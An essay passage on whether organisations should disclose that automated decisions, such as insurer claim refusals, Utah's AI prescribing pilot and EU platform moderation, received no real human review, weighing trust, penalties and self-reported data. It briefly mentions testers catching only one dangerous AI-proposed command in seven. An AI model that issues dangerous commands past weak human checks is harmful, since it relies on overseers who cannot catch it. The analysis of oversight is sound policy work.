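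The 2014 result is the most useful reply. Unlike the advisers in the first experiment, an insurer can change what it would have to disclose. If its managers are embarrassed to print "not reviewed" on 300,000 letters, they can hire more doctors or stop automating the hard cases. Managers who aren't embarrassed could behave like the coin advisers, so the letter should also give the share of unreviewed refusals that turn out to be wrong. A manager who loosens the software's standards would then have to publish a higher error rate.

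### Penalties for telling the truth

Where the law requires a review, an organisation can be worse off admitting that there was none than hiding it, so penalising the admission encourages concealment.

American aviation partly protects pilots who admit their mistakes. Since the 1970s, they have been able to report them to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a violation, though it can still record that one took place. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate acts or crimes.

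Utah's agreement with Doctronic applies this bargain to a company. The state suspends some of its licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension, and in return Doctronic must file monthly reports on how often physicians disagreed with the AI. The state can end the agreement at any time, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

The aviation model fits insurers poorly in one respect. A pilot who drifts off course has made a mistake, but an insurer that saves 25,000 hours of doctors' time by not opening files has made a business decision. If admitting the breach removed the penalty, insurers would admit it every year and continue. A better rule would excuse only the period before the admission, and only if the insurer reopened the affected cases. Legislators could also penalize a false record of approval much more heavily than an honest record of the same breach.

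### From one pilot to forty

Openly forgoing human review could also become ordinary. A state that permits it for thyroid pills may find the next request easier to grant. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October on three new trials that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In its slides, Utah asks the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Oskowitz imagines handing over other routine work, including ordering tests and analysing the results (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

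The expansion is quick given how little the first trial has shown. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of its measurements of benefits for later phases.

Concealed non-review also becomes normal, and nobody outside can object to it. Utah's medical board could demand a suspension because the agreement was made public, though late. The state has since removed one drug from the list, begun an outside evaluation and set up a joint working group with the board. There was no comparable public argument over Cigna's PxDx before journalists found out about it. Openness gives critics a chance to stop the spread of non-review, though they may lose. The public may also stop noticing "not reviewed" if it appears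 on every letter, as doctors stop noticing alerts.

### People trust the machine less

Admitting that no one reviewed a diagnosis may put patients off. In a 2019 study, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. Of those told that a doctor would make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those told that a computer would, although both groups were told that the two were equally accurate. If an honest label kept diabetics away from an accurate eye test, some could lose their sight.

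Schilke and Reimann reported a similar pattern in 2025, across 13 experiments on people who use AI in their work. People who admitted using AI were trusted less than those who kept quiet, and people exposed by someone else were trusted least. The latter result is especially relevant to an insurer that expects journalists and lawyers to examine its timestamps.

Whether lower trust does harm depends on how good the decisions are. Suppose 10% of an insurer's refusals are wrong and 5% of patients appeal. If the label makes patients suspicious enough that 15% appeal, more of the wrongly refused will get their money, but the insurer will have to pay people to hear the extra appeals. Suspicion of the eye test mostly does harm. Because the test went through a trial, clinics can reduce that suspicion by telling patients how it performed.

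### Platforms that report their own automation

All of this assumes that a record of no review is true. One very large public database of such records gives little reassurance that they are accurate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted a post, and all but the smallest platforms also send that statement to the database. One field records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

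Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, starting in September 2023, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. X described its moderation as manual in its statements, but described automated tools that detect and act on posts in its transparency report.

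That doesn't prove X lied. A company may call a decision manual because a person wrote the rule or because a moderator confirmed a batch of decisions. "Partially automated" is even broader, covering both a moderator who studied a post for ten minutes and one who approved the software's choice in a second. Platforms fill in the field themselves, and nobody checks the entries against what moderators saw on their screens.

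A "not reviewed" field at Smith's insurer would have the same weakness. The record with separate fields would reduce it, because the server fills in part of each entry. An outside auditor could then compare a sample of entries with the underlying logs. The database did at least expose the inconsistencies, because the platforms had to make specific claims that researchers could compare with others.

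### The case for keeping the click

Smith's employer could accept that her approvals are nominal and still have three fairly strong reasons to keep her in the process.

Smith's review stops some gross errors. Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven, but that is better than none. Smith might notice a hip replacement refusal addressed to a newborn, even at two seconds a case. If the software has no other check, removing her would let such errors through.

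If a faulty update made the software refuse every claim on a Friday night, the doctor working through the queue might also notice that something had changed. An insurer that removed this step would have to pay someone else to monitor the software, and it might not do so.

The third reason is that a formal step preserves a promise that people can hold an organization to. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the phrase "civilizing force of hypocrisy" for the way people who profess a principle for show can end up having to act on it. As long as an insurer says that doctors review its refusals, patients, regulators and its own doctors can demand that they do. If it openly drops that promise, they have less to hold it to, and reinstating a doctor would be a new expense rather than one the insurer already owed.

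Suppose Smith stays at her screen but the log reads "seen, not examined", as in the record with separate fields. Most of the first benefit should remain, because a glance is enough for her to catch the newborn's hip replacement. But she might look less carefully once nobody expects an examination, or the insurer might drop her step after seeing in writing how little it involves. The insurer could test whether the new wording makes doctors less careful by using it for half of them and planting the same obvious errors in every queue.

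The stop button would still work too, because it only needs someone present with the authority to press it. Smith would do this job better without the pretence of reviewing each case. Few physicians in the heart-sound trial, who judged cases one at a time, reported unprompted that their AI had deteriorated. An employee who watched the refusal rate on a chart, as laboratory staff watch their control samples, would be more likely to notice the bad update than one who clicked through 60 refusals.

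It is doubtful that admitting no one reviewed a claim weakens an insurer's duty to review it. In Cigna's case, the judge based his ruling on the promise in the benefit plans and on a California statute. Neither depends on what the company wrote in its log, so an insurer that recorded "seen, not examined" would still owe its patients a doctor's decision. The honest record would also strengthen that duty by making it much easier for patients to prove that they hadn't received one.

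Admitting that no one reviewed could also lead to the repeal of the duty to review. An insurer that has to admit every month that it is breaking a rule will lobby to change the rule, and it can show legislators that doctors haven't examined these refusals for years. If the promise of review comes only from the insurer's own policy, the insurer can rewrite the policy. Patients would then lose a protection that had existed mostly on paper, although the insurer would have to make the change in public, and Smith's former patients would have a chance to object.
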